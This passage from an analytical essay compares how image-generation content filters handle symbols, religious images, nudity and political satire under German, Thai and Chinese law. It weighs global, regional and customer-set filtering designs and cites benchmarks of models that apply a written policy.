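| Respectful portrait of Muhammad | Legal in Germany | Varies between services | Offensive to many Muslims, but not all |
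| Topless woman on a beach | Legal in Germany | Often banned | Ordinary on some beaches, shocking on others |
| Satirical picture of a head of state | Legal in many countries, a serious crime in Thailand if it insults the king | May break rules on realistic pictures of famous people | Offensive to the leader's supporters |

A classifier that has learned only the shape of a swastika will treat one carved on a temple the same as one on a Nazi flag. The surroundings usually distinguish the two, but a close-up leaves them out. Most of the violence policies that Song and colleagues wrote for their benchmark ban hate symbols outside news and historical records, and none has an exemption for worship. Whether a filter enforcing such a ban blocks the temple image therefore depends on whether it counts the carving as a hate symbol.

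A classifier can't identify Muhammad in the portrait by his features, because no agreed likeness of him exists. It could recognise some artistic conventions, such as a veiled face, but otherwise it needs the prompt to identify him. Section 166 of the *German Criminal Code* punishes insults to religious beliefs only if they are likely to disturb the public peace, so it doesn't cover a respectful portrait. Many Muslims object to any portrait of him, yet Persian and Ottoman artists painted him for Muslim patrons. A ban on all religious figures would avoid deciding whether to allow portraits of Muhammad, but it would also block a Christmas card of the baby Jesus.

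All five of Song and colleagues' nudity policies, even the lenient one for creative communities, would normally block the topless woman if her nipples were visible. The policy for general social media allows a man's bare chest and exempts cultural customs, with indigenous people as the example. Someone who grew up near a beach where women often sunbathe topless could reasonably ask why that doesn't count as a custom too.

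The legal risk of the satirical picture depends on who the leader is and where the picture appears. Thailand's Criminal Code sets a prison term of three to 15 years for insulting the king (section 112). Germany's Criminal Code also makes it an offence to disparage the president (section 90), but prosecutors need the president's permission to bring a case. Google's filter has a category for photorealistic pictures of celebrities, so it might allow a cartoon of a politician but block a realistic picture with the same joke.

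### What the law requires of generated images

Section 86a of Germany's criminal code bans the symbols of unconstitutional and terrorist organisations, including in pictures. It is a crime to distribute such a symbol, use it publicly, or produce content for either purpose, as Trips-Hebert (2021) explains in *Das strafbare Verwenden von Kennzeichen verfassungswidriger und terroristischer Organisationen*, a survey of court rulings for the German parliament. The maximum penalty is three years in prison.

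Section 86a does not require an image service to run a filter. Public use means that an indefinite number of people could see the symbol, so a picture shown only to the person who requested it probably doesn't count. If that person wants the picture for a leaflet, producing it could already be a crime. The two pictures may be identical, so a classifier can't distinguish these cases from the pixels alone.

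In Germany, using a banned symbol is generally a crime whatever the purpose, according to *Kennzeichen verfassungswidriger Organisationen* (2025), a paper by the parliament's research service. Courts make an exception if the picture's opposition to the organisation is obvious at first glance, as with a crossed-out swastika or one being dropped into a bin. A drawing that combined the EU flag with a swastika failed this test. So did a caricature in which a soldier with Israeli markings had a reflection wearing a swastika armband, because viewers would need time to work out what it meant. Subtle satire can therefore be riskier than blunt satire. The law separately exempts art, research, teaching, news reporting and history.

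Germany's ban can also cover badly drawn symbols. The Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 2002) ruled that a symbol is confusingly similar to a banned one if someone without special knowledge, who doesn't look closely, would mistake it for the original. Image models often distort symbols, so a filter that looks only for perfect swastikas could miss one with a misshapen arm that a German court would still treat as a swastika.

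Countries also differ in how they treat the hammer and sickle. German law bans it only when someone uses it as the emblem of the banned Communist Party of Germany. Trips-Hebert notes that section 335 of Hungary's Criminal Code and article 542 of Lithuania's code of administrative offences restrict the Soviet version under certain conditions. In China, a hammer and sickle is the emblem of the ruling party.

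The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, applies to public services that generate text, images, audio or video. It lists 31 risks. Some would be familiar anywhere, such as obscenity, racial or religious discrimination, and using a person's likeness without permission. Others include harming the national image and inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. A satirical picture of China's president could fall under several of the 31 risks, including damage to a person's reputation or honour.

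The main numerical test requires at least 90% of sampled content to be free of all 31 risks. The content is sampled directly from the model, before any other processing, so a company cannot use an output filter to raise a weak model's score to 90%. The company must have at least 2,000 test questions that cover every type of content the service generates, and must update them every month.

The standard also discourages excessive blocking. Services must refuse requests that are obviously extreme or clearly meant to produce illegal content, and must answer everything else. Testers must have at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse, on subjects such as China's political system, beliefs, culture and history. A company that blocked every picture of a temple as a precaution would have trouble with this part of the test.

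The standard explicitly requires a filter on generated content for models that run on a user's own device. It suggests keyword lists, which would not detect a prohibited symbol in a picture unless other software first described the symbol in words.

*TC260 National AI Standards* (2026), a guide by the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, classifies this standard as recommended and a separate one on labelling AI-generated content as mandatory. The recommended standard may carry more force than its classification suggests, because it is also meant to support the registration of AI services with the authorities.

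### Four ways to run one filter in many countries

A service can apply the strictest rules everywhere by combining every country's restrictions and enforcing all of them for every user. The classifier must recognise everything on the combined list, but the service doesn't need to determine where each user is. The rules stay the same when users travel, and a picture that passes should be acceptable wherever people share it.

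Applying every region's rules at once blocks a very large number of pictures. Song and colleagues include a "maximum neutrality" policy for global advertisers, which combines their Western, halal and kosher, Japanese and Indian rules. It blocks pork, beef, alcohol, tattoos, rude gestures and breaches of etiquette, so it would block a photo of friends having burgers and beer for both the beef and the alcohol. Even if each of 20 local rules independently blocked only 1% of pictures, together they would block about 18%.

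A cautious rule can also affect some customs far more than others. In *CulturalFrames* (2025), Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues wrote 983 prompts about everyday life in ten countries, such as grandchildren touching their grandfather's feet at an Indian temple. The filter on Google's Imagen 3 blocked 290 (29.5%), mainly because of rules against showing children. OpenAI's image model blocked five. Imagen's rules do not single out any culture, but family life and religious festivals are hard to depict without children.

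The strictest rule may also be impossible to define, because one country can require a service to answer questions about a subject that another restricts. Blocking more pictures cannot satisfy both countries.

A service can block a short list of content, such as CSAM, everywhere and add rules for particular countries. The classifier must then give a separate score for each added rule, because with a single "unsafe" score the service couldn't turn off Hungary's rule on red stars in other countries and still block everything else.

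National rules overlap to some extent. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a Georgetown University research centre's translation of an earlier draft of the Chinese standard, notes that some of the risks it lists are widely recognised internationally and others are specific to China. But countries can restrict the same category and define it differently. Most restrict obscenity, though not all of them would consider the topless woman obscene. If the core bans her, local additions cannot allow her, because they only make the filter stricter.

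**Limits by user location.** The service chooses the whole set of rules based on where the user seems to be. The classifier must produce the same separate scores, and the service must locate users reliably. Suppose it correctly locates 98% of its 10 million users in Germany. The other 200,000 get another country's rules, perhaps because they use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their traffic appear to come from elsewhere.

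Knowing a user's location doesn't always settle which law applies. A German tourist who jokes about the Thai king from a hotel in Bangkok is subject to Thai law, whatever country is on the account. In another case, a man put swastikas on a website while he was in Czechia. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) found that he had used them publicly, but acquitted him on that count because section 86a then required the use to take place in Germany. Germany has since extended the offence to some acts abroad, so a service cannot simply match each user to one country's law.

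Sharing is an even bigger weakness of location rules, because someone can legally make a picture in one country and send it to a group chat in another within seconds. By then the output filter has already run, and only the messaging service or social network can still restrict the picture.

A provider could let each customer choose what the filter blocks. A museum could allow historical Nazi symbols, and a children's publisher could block all weapons. Google already offers similar settings that control whether images can show people or children. This design needs a classifier with narrow, well-documented categories, and a minimum standard that no customer can switch off.

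Letting customers choose the filter settings is the best of the four options for matters of taste, since a customer usually knows its audience better than the service does. It is less reliable for legal compliance. A small company may not know that its joke about the EU flag could be a crime in Germany, and its users may live in 30 countries. Customers also tend to leave settings alone, and the default then applies worldwide. They are also limited to the settings the service offers. Google's published filter categories include sex, violence and celebrities, but nothing specific to religion, so a customer who wants to avoid pictures of Muhammad has to build a separate check.

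### The argument for local rules

1. People in different places judge the same pictures differently.
2. A single worldwide rule therefore imposes some people's judgement on others.
3. Outsiders should not decide for a community, because they know less about it and do not answer to it.
4. So a service should apply the rules of each place.

The surveys described earlier support the first premise but weaken the conclusion. In Davani and colleagues' study of offensive comments, differences between individuals explained far more of the variation than differences between countries. A national rule would therefore also impose some people's judgement on others in the same country.

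The second premise is true of a strict worldwide rule but less clearly true of a permissive one, because a permissive rule doesn't force anyone to request a picture. Defenders of local rules can reply that pictures spread, so a Hindu who would never ask for a sexual picture of a goddess may still see one that somebody else made.

The third premise is the most appealing, but it assumes that the community writes the local rule. Usually a government writes it, or a company guesses what the local norms are. *Harmonizing Global Voices* (Chan, Redondo García et al., 2023) notes that critics accused TikTok in 2020 of suppressing LGBTQ+ content in countries such as Turkey, where homosexuality is legal but often stigmatised. TikTok may have believed it was respecting local norms, but gay people in Turkey are also part of the local community, and a rule made in their country's name worked against them.

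### The argument for common rules

1. Governments and majorities can use local rules to censor critics and suppress minorities.
2. A filter makes this easier, because it stops a picture before anyone sees it and usually leaves no public record.
3. A common standard would deny them that tool.
4. So a service should apply the same rules everywhere.

According to CSET, a Chinese draft on labelling training data treats censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as part of "safety". A classifier trained on such labels would flag political satire much as it flags gore.

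One objection is that many local rules have nothing to do with silencing critics. Germany banned Nazi symbols to stop Nazi organisations from reviving, and its courts publish their reasons and allow exceptions. Courts reduce the danger of misuse but don't remove it, and a ban with a good purpose can still expand. Verfassungsblog's *Signs and Symbols* (2023) criticises the ban (section 86a) in connection with a slogan from pro-Palestinian protests in Berlin, and calls the law "disturbing" in its current form and practice.

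The second premise describes how services usually behave, but they could behave differently. A service could tell the user that it blocked a picture under a particular law and publish how often it blocked pictures under that law. That would make censorship easier to see and challenge, at least where the government allowed such notices.

The third premise faces two difficulties. A company that refuses to follow a country's law may have to leave, and then critics and minorities there lose the service along with everyone else. The people who write a common standard may also mistake their own norms for everyone's. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) wrote five policies for testing filters and described two as reflecting widely accepted norms. One of those two permits romantic relationships "aligned with procreative or socially cohesive values". A filter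 that applied this policy everywhere could easily block depictions of gay couples, whom a common standard is supposed to protect.

The two arguments conflict less once the three meanings of "prohibited" are separated. Common rules make most sense for serious harm to identifiable people, such as CSAM and fake sexual images of a classmate, because the harm is the same whatever country the victim lives in. Local rules make most sense for specific laws with published limits and independent courts, and the service should apply them only in the country that made them. Content that is merely offensive is better left to customers and users, who can choose stricter settings without restricting everyone else. When a law's purpose is censorship, the company has to decide whether to comply or leave the country, however good its filter is.

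### What policy-reading models make easier

If a model reads the policy, a service can use the same model everywhere and write a separate policy for each country or customer. The service could describe Germany's exceptions, including the one for crossed-out swastikas, and change the text after a new ruling. PolicyShiftGuard, which Song and colleagues trained, also outputs the category with each block, so a service could tell users whether the reason was a law or the service's own policy.

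It is much less certain whether these models follow unfamiliar rules well enough. Piao and colleagues applied their five policies to the same 62 pairs of pictures, and the share counted as unsafe ranged from 0% to 59%. They found that models trained under one policy did far worse under unfamiliar ones. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a similar test, in which researchers add or delete rules and check whether the model's verdict on the same content changes.

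The larger version of PolicyShiftGuard scored 72.1% on Song and colleagues' test of opposite verdicts, well above the general models. But its accuracy on single verdicts fell from 86.3% under the kinds of policy it was trained on to 69.9% under new ones, which included the halal and kosher, Japanese and Indian rules. People scored 88% and 90% respectively. A company entering a new country would be using the model under new policies, where it is less accurate.

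These scores measure whether a model follows a rule as written, even if the rule is wrong. Song and colleagues had three AI models describe each picture, then used fixed rules to turn the descriptions into verdicts. The halal and kosher rule blocks all alcohol, although wine is part of Jewish ritual. It also allows shellfish, which kosher law forbids. A model with a perfect score would make both mistakes every time. VALOR's lists of sensitive places and acts have the same weakness.

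A model may also need local knowledge that the policy leaves out. Chan and colleagues trained language models on news from ten places and tested them on podcast text from four English-speaking countries. All ten detected rule-breaking content better than a model without this training, and the one trained on Indian news did well on British podcasts. The researchers suggest that more recent training data may explain part of the improvement. The result is therefore weak evidence that local knowledge caused the improvement, and the study did not test images.

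Song and colleagues wrote their policies mainly in English and in a short, regular format. They acknowledge that the benchmark covers few jurisdictions and leaves out long legal texts, multilingual policies and video. Performance under real statutes is therefore largely untested. German court rulings would make a good first test, because judges have already decided which pictures fall under section 86a. Researchers could give a model the law in German along with the crossed-out swastika, the EU flag and the soldier's reflection, and lawyers could check whether its verdicts and reasons matched those of the courts.
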